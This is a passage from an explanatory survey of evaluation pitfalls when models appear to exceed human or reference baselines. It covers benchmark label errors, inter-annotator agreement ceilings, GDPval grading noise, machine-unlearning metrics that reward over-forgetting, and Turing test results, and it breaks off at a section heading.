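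Many newer tests get their labels from a rule, which a model can learn. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) searched seven tests for questions on which stronger models agree with the label less often than weaker ones. Of the 200 most suspicious labels, 95% were wrong. Many of the errors came from rules that reward meeting a formal requirement over giving the better reply, and others were copied from older datasets. In one case, the reply labeled as better said that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan.

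Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, while other reward models agreed with 38%. They suggest that the model's 40 million training examples may have included test questions by accident, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to these tests, but the model's answers alone can't show which happened. Any score above the ceiling likewise proves that a model reproduced errors, but explaining why it did requires other evidence, such as the training data.

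### Agreeing with people more than people agree with each other

For many tasks, such as judging which of two replies is better, the only answer key is human opinion. Researchers then check how often a model agrees with people, and often compare this with how often people agree with one another. An accurate model should exceed the rate of agreement between people, so that rate is not a ceiling.

Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

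0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

If each person is right 80% of the time, a model that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time, because only the person's errors cause disagreement. A model that is right 90% of the time agrees with each of them 74% of the time.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) reports the best-known result of this kind. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of chatbot comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. If the errors were independent, GPT-4 would be right 94% of the time and a single expert 89%, making GPT-4 the better judge. A perfect judge would have agreed with the experts 89% of the time.

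But the calculation would be the same if "right" were replaced by "popular". Suppose that for every question, 80% of people prefer the longer reply, whether or not it is better. Two random people then agree 68% of the time, while a program that always picks the longer reply agrees with a random person 80% of the time. High agreement therefore shows that a model predicts common opinion well, but checking whether that opinion is correct requires an independent measure.

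A model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may still be well short of perfect. Philippov and colleagues compared lexicographers with a top model on 307 hard questions, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for full agreement. For broad word senses, the lexicographers' agreement was 0.805 with one another and 0.812 with the model, not a clear difference. For fine distinctions, the values were 0.600 and 0.551, and the model was clearly worse. Chance plays almost no role in these figures, so if the lexicographers' errors rarely coincided, each would be right about √0.805, or 90%, of the time on the broad senses. A perfect solver's agreement with them would then have been about 0.90.

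#### The limit for correlations

The same square root appears when people give ratings on a scale. The reliability of a measurement is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same things, for example two people's ratings of the same essays. Even a perfect predictor can't match the random part of a rating, so

highest possible correlation = √reliability

This is the noise ceiling for brain recordings from the first section in another form.

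*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports data on people's star ratings of restaurant reviews. Pairs of annotators had an average correlation of 0.67, and GPT-4o's correlation with the human ratings was 0.80. That does not by itself make GPT-4o superhuman. Noise in the ratings limits any method's correlation to √0.67 = 0.82 with one annotator and about 0.93 with the average of three, which is less noisy. If GPT-4o is compared with the average, a human should be compared with the average of the others too, since any rater correlates better with an average than with one person.

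### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues propose a test for deciding whether a language model can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items, and compares the model with each person in turn:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators agree with the model, and what share agree with the person set aside.
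2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus an allowance, ε, for the higher cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

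Suppose that on 100 items the model is closer to the other annotators on 15, the person is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the model scores 0.80 and the person 0.85. The allowance for crowd workers lowers the threshold to 0.75, which the model exceeds, but chance could easily produce that lead (p ≈ 0.2). The allowance for experts lowers the threshold to 0.65, and the model passes (p ≈ 0.007). A model can therefore pass even if it loses to the person more often than it wins. Passing shows that the model is good enough for the price, but to claim that it is better than people, the allowance would have to be zero.

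Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with fixed answer options, the ideal judge by this standard always gives the annotators' majority answer. A judge is therefore penalized for being right when the majority is wrong. That is reasonable if the goal is to match the annotators' shared opinion, but the test can't identify a model that is more accurate than the annotators.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on the tenth, a set of chatbot comparisons from MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues had also used. Pairs of experts agreed on 66% of the comparisons, and GPT-4o matched the majority on 68%. With only 120 items and so much disagreement among the experts, a model would have needed a large advantage to pass.

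The test requires the same people to annotate all the items, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human answers per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. In trials of 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 95, though some of that increase may be due to chance, since only the best of five results was counted. In many of the passing cases, agreement rose, as one would expect if the model made fewer errors than the person it replaced. The results depended mainly on the task, so success on one kind of annotation is weak evidence of success on another.

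### Human translations and summaries

A reference can also be a human-written text. Readers sometimes prefer a machine's version, and two older studies show how much that preference can depend on who the readers are and what they compare the machine's text with.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-examined translations from a yearly competition in which crowd workers had rated some machine systems above human translators. Professional translators read the texts in context and marked each error by type and severity. They clearly preferred the human translations. The crowd workers had apparently put the machines ahead because they missed errors that the professionals noticed.

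The standard datasets for news summarization use lines that news sites published with their articles as reference summaries, and these are often poor. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) found that evaluators preferred summaries by language models to these references. The researchers then hired freelance writers to produce better summaries, and evaluators rated the best models about equal to the writers. The models' earlier lead was due to weak references, but matching paid writers was still a strong result for 2023.

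Current models are far better than the ones in these studies, so the verdicts are out of date. Comparisons still need competent judges and a competent human text.

### Professional work judged blind

GDPval, the set of 1,320 work tasks mentioned in the first section, has both. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work and produce the finished documents, spreadsheets or slides. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the model and the human, spending over an hour on each comparison. Each model made three attempts at each of these tasks, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task.

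In the first GDPval results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Scores then rose quickly. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a result of 70.9%, and an update of the benchmark put the top model at roughly 74% wins and ties. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a September 2026 model, lists several scores for professional work but none for GDPval.

Counting ties with wins makes these figures look better than they are. If two equally good experts tie in a fifth of comparisons, each wins or ties 60% of the time, so a model that only equals the professionals would score above 50%.

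Noise in the grading pulls results the other way, towards 50%. Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that graders err independently, this means each grader picks the better deliverable 82% of the time. A model that was better on every task would therefore win only 82% of comparisons, and one that won 65% would be better on about 73% of tasks. This noise also showed up when Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to look at tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The new expert thought the model's version was better in 23% of these ratings.

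Each win is over a single deliverable from one professional. If graders made no errors, a model that won 70% of comparisons, with no ties, would be ahead of a typical professional in the sample but could still lose to the best ones every time. The deliverable may also not be its author's best work. To show that a model beats the best human work, researchers would need to collect several experts' attempts at each task and compare the model with the strongest one.

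A win also doesn't show why the grader preferred the work. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. Telling GPT-5 to check its formatting and avoid wordiness, along with other general advice, raised its win rate by 5 points. The comparison was not fully blind, because graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

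The tasks are also easier to specify than most real work, since the model gets all the information it needs at the start and never has to ask a colleague. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Finally, a win rate treats all losses alike. Experts most often rated GPT-5's losing deliverables as usable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings, however, were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", for example because of a wrong diagnosis. An expert has to review the work to find these cases, which takes 109 minutes per task on average. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the professionals, and its deliverable was better than theirs 39% of the time. If an expert reviews each deliverable and redoes the ones that fall short, the work gets done only 1.12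 times as fast as without the model.

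## Unlearned models that forget more than a retrained model

In machine unlearning, forgetting more than the retrained model is usually an error, because the retrained model is the target to match. By contrast, when a model outscores the people it is compared with, the lead may be real progress.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. A company may have to do this if a user asks it to delete their photos, or if it had no licence for some of the texts it used. Deleting the files doesn't undo their influence on the model. The reliable solution is to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data, called the retain set, but this can take nearly as much computation as the original training. Unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead, and researchers judge the result by how closely it resembles the retrained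 model.

The retrained model can still do well on the forget set, the data to be removed. A classifier that wasn't trained on a particular photo of a cat will usually still recognise the cat, because it was trained on photos of other cats. An unlearned model that gets nearly all such photos wrong therefore fails to match the retrained model, even if it seems to have forgotten the photos thoroughly.

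### A definition that works in both directions

Training involves chance, so retraining can produce many slightly different models, and so can unlearning. The target is therefore the whole range of retrained models, with the probability of each. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, use a definition inspired by differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting individuals in a dataset. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

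Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

No kind of model may be much more likely to result from unlearning than from retraining, or the reverse. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. An ε of 0.1 permits a ratio of up to about 1.11. If ε and δ are both 0, the two procedures produce identical distributions of models and the unlearning is exact.

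Suppose that 75% of retrained models classify a certain deleted photo correctly, but only 10% of unlearned models do. The ratio is 7.5, so with δ = 0, ε is at least ln 7.5, or about 2.0. Now suppose instead that 97% of unlearned models classify it correctly, so 3% get it wrong, compared with 25% of retrained models. That ratio is 8.3, so ε is at least 2.1. By this definition, the method that forgot too much is about as far from retraining as the one that forgot too little.

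### How excessive forgetting gives the data away

Overshoot matters in practice because it can reveal what a model was made to forget. If a model recognises almost every face except a few hundred, somebody probably asked for those few hundred to be removed. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) called this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

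Many unlearning methods can easily make a model perform worse on the forget set than a retrained model would. They raise the model's loss on that set or train the model to give its examples random labels. Both techniques push the model away from the right answers, and neither is designed to stop when the model performs like one that never saw the data.

In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) compared ten such methods on image classifiers. In one experiment they removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The retrained model classified 94.2% of the deleted images and 94.3% of the test images correctly, as expected, since it had seen neither. After AMUN, a method that trains on versions of the deleted images altered to fool the model, the figures were 87.9% and 91.8%, so the unlearned model did worse on the deleted images than on images it had never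 seen.

#### An attack that is usually wrong is still a good attack

Researchers test for such traces with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether an example was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so the attacker can give each example a familiarity score, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

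To evaluate unlearning, researchers compare the scores of deleted examples with those of examples that were never in the training data. They usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deleted example scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores distinguish the two groups no better than chance.

It is tempting to think that an AUC of 0.30 is even safer, because the attack fails more often than it succeeds. But it means that in 70% of pairs, the deleted example looks less familiar than the unseen one. An attacker who reverses the verdict is right 70% of the time:

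AUC of the reversed attack = 1 − AUC = 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

The attacker has to know to reverse the verdict, but can easily find this out by applying the same unlearning method to another model and checking the result. The relevant measure is how far the unlearned model's AUC is from the retrained model's AUC, which is close to 0.5 when the forget set is a random sample.

An AUC of 0.5 doesn't prove that unlearning worked either. If half the deleted examples look far too familiar and the other half far too unfamiliar, the two errors cancel in the AUC. An attacker who looks for extreme values in both directions could still pick out most of the deleted examples.

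### What the common scores reward

The simplest measure is accuracy on the forget set, which many papers report as "lower is better". Mirlach and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, again with 1% of the images removed, show why this is a poor guide and why even matching the retrained model's forget-set accuracy proves little. Their method, ReGUn, trains the model to treat deleted images as the original model treats unseen images of the same classes, rather than pushing the model away from the right answers.

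| | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack AUC | Average gap to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 75.2% | 75.3% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Original model | 100% | 75.5% | 0.76 | 12.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 75.6% | 66.7% | 0.60 | 7.0 |
| Bad Teacher | 73.9% | 68.6% | 0.30 | 7.3 |
| ReGUn | 76.9% | 69.2% | 0.47 | 3.0 |

Plain fine-tuning, which just continues training on the remaining data, comes within half a point of the retrained model's forget accuracy, but its test accuracy falls by almost 9 points. The fine-tuned model is 9 points more accurate on the deleted images than on unseen ones, so it still retains information about them. General damage to the model happened to lower its forget accuracy to the right level. The attack's AUC of 0.60 supports this reading.

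Bad Teacher errs in the opposite direction, as it tends to give the correct labels of deleted images lower probabilities than a retrained model would. It trains the model to imitate an incompetent teacher on the deleted images and a competent one on the rest. The attack compares the probability that the model gives the correct label with the average from four models that never saw the deleted images. Its AUC against Bad Teacher is 0.30, which is as revealing as 0.70 because an attacker can reverse the guesses. That is not much better than the original model's 0.76. Accuracy doesn't measure this problem because the correct class can still rank first when its probability is suspiciously low.

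The same method produced a more extreme case with a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. The unlearned model's accuracy was within about 2 points of the retrained model's on the retained, deleted and test images. Its attack AUC was 0.25, so anyone who reversed the attack's guesses could tell a deleted image from an unseen one in three out of four such pairs.

#### The average gap

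The last column of the table averages the absolute differences from the retrained model in retain accuracy, forget accuracy, test accuracy and AUC, all in percentage points. Because the differences are absolute, the average penalises forgetting too much as well as too little, which is a clear improvement on "lower is better". On CIFAR-10, AMUN's average gap was 3.9 points, the same as that of the original model before any unlearning.

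But the average gap hides whether a method forgets too little or too much. Fine-tuning and Bad Teacher have nearly the same gap, even though fine-tuning leaves the deleted images more familiar to the model than retraining would, and Bad Teacher makes them less familiar. The average can also hide a large privacy failure when the three accuracies are close to the retrained model's.

Even a perfect method wouldn't get a gap of zero, because retrained models vary from seed to seed. The standard deviation over three seeds was 1.2 points for the retrained model's forget accuracy and 1.6 for its AUC. If the scores vary independently and follow a normal distribution, two retrained models would typically have an average gap of about 0.9. ReGUn's average gap of 3.0 is larger than seed variation alone would typically produce.

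#### Attack scores read in one direction

Even some researchers who argue for matching the retrained model still treat lower scores as better. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed a whole class from CIFAR-10 and reported a membership attack score for each method, marking lower scores as better. The retrained model scored 26.3%, while the methods Amnesiac, SSD and SCRUB scored 4.2%, 4.9% and 40.2%, respectively.

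SCRUB is the closest to the retrained model, at 14 points away compared with 21 to 22 for the other two methods, even though ranking them by score puts it far behind. An attack score well below the retrained model's is a reason for suspicion, especially when the retrained model's own score is not at chance.

#### Scores for language models

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a language model can forget invented authors. Because these authors don't exist, a model retrained without them can't have learned about them from other sources. For each question, *TOFU* calculates a truth ratio, which compares the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers and to a correct one. It then compares the distributions of these ratios in the unlearned and retrained models using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The "forget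 quality" is the p-value of this test. Since the test responds to a gap in either direction, a model that forgets more than the retrained one also gets a low forget quality.

A high p-value can mean that there were too few questions, a problem that equivalence tests avoid. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions and its largest has 400. With 40 questions, the test detects a difference at the usual 5% level only if the gap between the distributions is above about 0.30, while a gap of 0.10 is enough with 400. A method can therefore look better on the small set without being any closer to the target.

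*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with news articles and books, has a privacy score that keeps the direction of the error:

privacy leakage = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

Here the AUC is the probability that a deleted text looks less familiar than an unseen one. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.3 scores −40% and has forgotten too little, while one with 0.7 scores +40% and has forgotten too much. The best score is 0, which means the two models' AUCs match.

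Other parts of MUSE measure how closely the model's output overlaps with the deleted text, and count a lower overlap as better without comparing it with the retrained model's. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object to this kind of scoring. A retrained model may still give partly correct or reasonable answers, so its overlap is above zero. A model that refuses every question has an overlap close to zero, so it scores better despite behaving differently from the retrained model. They also report that several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and counted only whether the unlearned model failed to reproduce the answers, which can detect too little forgetting but not too much.

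### Testing one example at a time

Averages over the forget set can also hide people whose privacy got worse. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks that use one rule for all examples with attacks tailored to each example. The tailored attacks were much stronger, so earlier papers had overestimated how well unlearning protects privacy. Several methods made some deleted examples harder to detect and others easier. Unlearning could also weaken protection for people whose data stayed in the training set.

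A tailored attack needs many models. In 2023, Triantafillou and colleagues used this approach in a competition with 1,121 teams at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The original model estimated people's ages from photos of their faces, and some of the people wanted their photos removed. Unlearning could take at most about a fifth as long as retraining.

To score a method, the organisers produce many unlearned and many retrained models with different seeds. For each deleted photo, they record how confident every model is in the correct answer. They then look for the rule that best separates the two groups of models, and convert its error rates into an estimate of ε:

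ε = max{ ln( (1 − δ − FPR) / FNR ), ln( (1 − δ − FNR) / FPR ) }

FPR and FNR are the shares of each group of models that the rule puts in the wrong group. Suppose δ is 0. If both rates are 50%, the groups look alike and ε is 0. If both are 10%, ε is ln 9, or about 2.2.

Some of the rules use a single threshold and assign values above it to whichever group has the higher median, so they detect excessive forgetting as easily as incomplete forgetting. Other rules use two thresholds and assign the values between them to the group with the sharper peak. These detect a method whose models all have nearly the same confidence in a photo, when retrained models' confidence would vary.

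#### How extra accuracy can buy worse forgetting

The organisers combine the ε values of all deleted photos into a forgetting score F, for which higher is better. The final score also takes accuracy into account:

final score = F × (unlearned retain accuracy / retrained retain accuracy) × (unlearned test accuracy / retrained test accuracy)

The two ratios are meant to penalise methods that damage the model, but the formula as written has no cap, so a ratio above 1 earns a bonus.

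Suppose a retrained model and an unlearned model have the same retain accuracy, but the retrained model gets 70% on the test set and the unlearned model gets 77%. The test ratio is 1.10, so a forgetting score of 0.80 becomes a final score of 0.88. A method that matches retraining in accuracy would need a forgetting score of 0.88 to get the same result. If the unlearned model's retain and test accuracies were both 10% higher than the retrained model's, its forgetting score would be multiplied by 1.10² = 1.21. That score could then be 17% lower than the score of a method that only matches retraining in accuracy, and the two would still tie.

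The extra accuracy may come from the deleted data. In that case, failing to forget lowers F but also raises the ratios, which partly offsets the penalty. Capping each ratio at 1 would prevent this while still penalizing lost accuracy.

### Why an unlearned model can be more accurate

Unlearned models sometimes outperform retrained ones on new data. This seems paradoxical, since both are supposed to have learned from the same data. The two likely explanations have very different implications for whether the unlearning worked.

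An unlearned model starts with everything the original model learned and is often repaired with more training on the retain set. The retrained model starts from random weights. If its training stops too early, the unlearned model outperforms it because the reference is undertrained.

*ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026) tested unlearning in recommender systems, the programs that propose products or films. In some experiments on removing a user's interactions with sensitive products, the unlearned models recommended as well as the retrained ones or better. Lubitzsch and colleagues suggest that the time limits explain this. Training, retraining and unlearning were each limited to one day, so an unlearned model could benefit from up to a day of original training plus its repair phase, while the retrained model had one day in total. The researchers expect the lead to shrink with longer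 retraining but didn't test this.

The other explanation is that the unlearning failed and the deleted data still help the model. Results from *Graph Unlearning* by Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), a study of citation networks, point this way. Its models sorted scientific papers by subject, using their text and the citations that link them. The table shows two of the study's methods after 80% of the training papers were deleted. The "unseen" columns give the share of deleted papers that a membership attack classified as absent from the training data.

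| Dataset | Retrained: accuracy | TNMPP: accuracy | TNMPP: unseen | CNNF: accuracy | CNNF: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.5% | 78.1% | 73% | 76.5% | 91% |
| Citeseer | 61.9% | 67.5% | 73% | 65.2% | 99% |
| Pubmed | 69.9% | 76.9% | 58% | 74.6% | 85% |

Both methods beat retraining in every comparison, and on every dataset the more accurate method forgot less. TNMPP gives each deleted paper a new label, the average of the model's predictions for the papers linked to it. Some of those linked papers are in the training data, which Guan and colleagues say helps accuracy but hinders forgetting. CNNF averages only over linked papers that share the deleted paper's subject and weren't in the training data.

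Guan and colleagues attribute the unlearned model's lead over the retrained model to its head start from the original training. As a check, they fine-tuned the original model on the remaining papers without unlearning, and it also beat the retrained model. But the original model had trained on the deleted papers too, so this check can't distinguish the head start from the deleted papers' lingering influence. They report that the retrained model settled after about 500 passes through the data and that they trained it for 1,600, so a lack of training time isn't a convincing explanation either.

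The design of both methods makes it more likely that the deleted papers still influence the model. Both keep training on the text of those papers, only with softer labels. CNNF also uses each deleted paper's true subject to choose the new label, so the model can keep learning from much of the information it was supposed to lose. CNNF also uses the subjects of test papers, which the retrained model is never given.

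The high "unseen" rates don't show whether the unlearned model forgets more than a retrained one, because Guan and colleagues don't report the retrained model's rate. A rate of 99% could match it or exceed it. A better accuracy comparison would give the retrained model the same extra training on the retain set that the unlearned model received. If the unlearned model were still more accurate, the extra training would not explain the difference, and the first explanation to check would be surviving influence from the forgotten data.

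### Models that match on the outside only

An unlearned model can match a retrained model on every score so far and still differ from it internally. A network converts an input into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer, called the head, turns these into an answer. Two models with different features can give the same answers if their heads make up for the difference.

Consider two models that each have one feature and one weight. Model A has a feature of 1 and a weight of 2, while model B has a feature of 2 and a weight of 1, so both output 2. When both heads take one training step on this input, each weight changes in proportion to the feature, so the output changes in proportion to the feature squared. If A's output falls by 0.1 to 1.9, B's falls by 0.4 to 1.6, and the two models no longer agree.

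Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, proved a general version of this. They also tested eight unlearning methods by removing 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes from an image classifier. Most of the methods did well on the usual scores. They then froze each model's features and trained a new head to tell 102 kinds of flowers apart.

The new head was 90.3% accurate with the retrained model's features and 89.7% accurate with the original model's. Seven of the eight unlearned models reached only 75.5% to 85.6%. The eighth reached 89.7%, but its features had hardly changed from the original's. The seven had lost useful features that a model retrained without the 20 classes still has, a kind of overshoot that the usual scores miss. Accuracy tended to be lower when more of the retrained model's features were missing. For one method, restoring the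 missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not, so the missing features probably caused the loss.

Unlearning may also require a model to learn something new. Dolgova and colleagues built a dataset in which a simple shortcut predicts the answer everywhere, while a more complex pattern predicts it in most of the data and is reversed in a small part. The original model relies on the shortcut. A model retrained without the small part relies mainly on the complex pattern, which the original model never learned. Training on random labels never reaches the same balance between the two, and raising the loss on the deleted data can take nearly as long as retraining. Because the dataset is artificial, the result shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

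Yong and colleagues compared the models' features directly, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the structure is identical. On images of the removed class, retrained models from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.80 to one another. SCRUB's average similarity to them was 0.52, lower than the original model's 0.58, so SCRUB had changed the features without bringing them closer to the target. Yet it got 0% of these images right, the same as the retrained model.

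How much this matters depends on what happens to the model next. If people only see its answers, matching the retrained model's answers may be enough. But if developers train it further, or publish its weights so that others can, the hidden differences can begin to affect its answers.

### Whether the retrained model is the right target

Everything so far assumes that an unlearned model should match a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues argue that "unlearning" should mean exactly that, and that language model researchers overuse the word. Many of these researchers want a model to stop explaining how to build weapons, or to say nothing about a certain person. Yoon and colleagues would call these aims suppression, editing or alignment, because they are defined by a policy about what the model should say, not by a set of data to delete.

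Their best example is a model trained without permission on someone's worked solutions to mathematics problems. If its developers then teach it to fail on those exact problems, it will seem to have forgotten them when tested, but the stolen solutions may still make it better at mathematics in general. Under the strict definition, it may keep that skill only if a retrained model would have it too. A low score on the deleted problems doesn't show whether the model meets this condition, so the retrained model has to be the target for deletion.

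For dangerous knowledge, matching a retrained model may not be enough. Even without the documents that describe a weapon, a retrained model might work out the method from ordinary chemistry texts, so someone who wants to prevent misuse has good reason to aim for less knowledge than that model has. WMDP, a test of knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help an attacker, counts lower accuracy as success and uses no retrained model. As a reference, the retrained model is then at most a baseline.

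A result that overshoots as deletion can still help the user who asked for it. Lubitzsch and colleagues measure the share of users who asked for the removal of sensitive products, such as alcohol, but still get them recommended. Their score is the retrained model's share minus the unlearned model's, so a positive value is good. In one experiment with food products, a method scored +18 points. A model that had never seen a user's wine purchases would still recommend wine to some users, because people with similar tastes buy it. If the goal is deletion, +18 is therefore an overshoot that might reveal who made a request, but it is what a person with an addiction wanted.

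Lubitzsch and colleagues also object on practical grounds to measuring the distance from a retrained model. Retraining can produce many equally valid models that are far apart, so a large distance doesn't prove that unlearning failed. This is a fair criticism of comparisons with a single retrained model. Yong and colleagues address it by retraining ten models and checking whether the unlearned model lies outside their range, but retraining a large language model ten times is hardly affordable.

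An unlearned model's score can be too low, even when the aim is to score below the retrained model. On questions with four options, a model without any relevant knowledge gets 25% right. If a model gets only 5%, it is avoiding the correct answers, which requires recognising them. A user who rules out the model's choice and guesses among the other three is right about 32% of the time (95% / 3). If a model scored 5% on questions with two options, reversing its answers would give 95%. For dangerous knowledge, the sensible target is therefore chance level.

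A model that scores at chance may still have knowledge it has only stopped showing. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which supposedly forgotten content came back when researchers rephrased a question, asked it in another language, trained the model a little further, or even quantized it, which developers do to save memory. Developers need tests like these to support a claim that a model has lost a dangerous ability, but to support a claim of deletion they need to compare the model with a retrained one.

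## Imitations judged more real than the real thing

Some machine imitations score better than the real thing, both with human judges and on automatic measures. In a test of realism, such as whether a chatbot can pass as a person, even a perfect imitation should only tie. GDPval differs because its graders chose the better piece of work, so a machine could win on merit.

### The Turing test

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person.

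In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this game with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants took turns as interrogators and human witnesses. An interrogator chatted with a human witness and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also instructed some models to play a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

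| Machine | Students | Prolific | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If a machine wrote exactly like the human witnesses, interrogators could only guess, and the machine would win 50% of its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254, far more than luck would explain. Its messages must have differed from people's in ways the interrogators noticed and misread. As with a privacy attack that is usually wrong, reversing the interrogators' verdicts would identify the machine correctly 73% of the time.

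Jones and Bergen explain that a verdict depends on how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, and how badly it fits their idea of an AI. Either idea can be wrong. For example, some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the language models won by making mistakes as a person would, rather than by displaying their knowledge.

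#### A machine that imitates only the most convincing people

A machine can win more than half its games without writing anything a person wouldn't write. Suppose half of all human witnesses are chatty and half are curt, and interrogators always choose a chatty witness over a curt one. A machine that imitates chatty people perfectly wins half its games against chatty witnesses and all its games against curt ones, or 75% overall.

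Jones and Bergen similarly suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old. If so, the machine imitates one kind of person well but people in general poorly, because real people vary and the persona doesn't. The interrogators are then misjudging how common each kind of person is.

#### Longer conversations and other formats

In a replication with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 with the same persona won 59% of 150 games, Llama 3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5's lead over people was only just statistically significant. It was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the longer conversations or the change of model caused the difference.

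The score an imitation needs to tie with the real thing depends on the test's format and isn't always 50%. In an earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each interrogator talked to one witness and judged whether it was human. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of cases and real people in 67%. GPT-4 needed 67% to tie, so it was still less convincing than people. The result can be different when people only read transcripts of such conversations, as the title of a study by Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, indicates.

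#### Whether fooling ordinary judges is enough

GPT-4.5 passed the standard version of Turing's test, but that doesn't show that it behaves like a person. Turing didn't specify who the interrogators should be, though Jones and Bergen note that the standard version uses ordinary people and requires only that they do no better than chance. One could argue that the test was always about fooling interrogators, so it doesn't matter why they were fooled. The reason also doesn't matter for the danger of deception, since a fraudster's chatbot only has to convince ordinary victims.

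Even if judges picked the imitation and the real thing about equally often, that would not show that the two are the same. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two reasons why judges may fail to tell a machine from a person. Either the texts contain no usable difference, or they contain one and the judges miss it. The researchers paired 120 answers by people with 120 by GPT-5, all correct answers to questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. Each of 1,920 people judged one pair. They were right about 55% of the time when asked to find the human answer and about 65% of the time when asked to find the machine's.

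A simple statistical model did much better, at 92.5%, using features such as punctuation, typing errors and length. The human judges still relied on length, which had been a good clue with GPT-4 but not with GPT-5. When GPT-5 was the judge, it relied on the right features and clearly outperformed them. Human judges can therefore come close to chance on texts that a simple model can easily tell apart.

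### Faces that look more human than photographs

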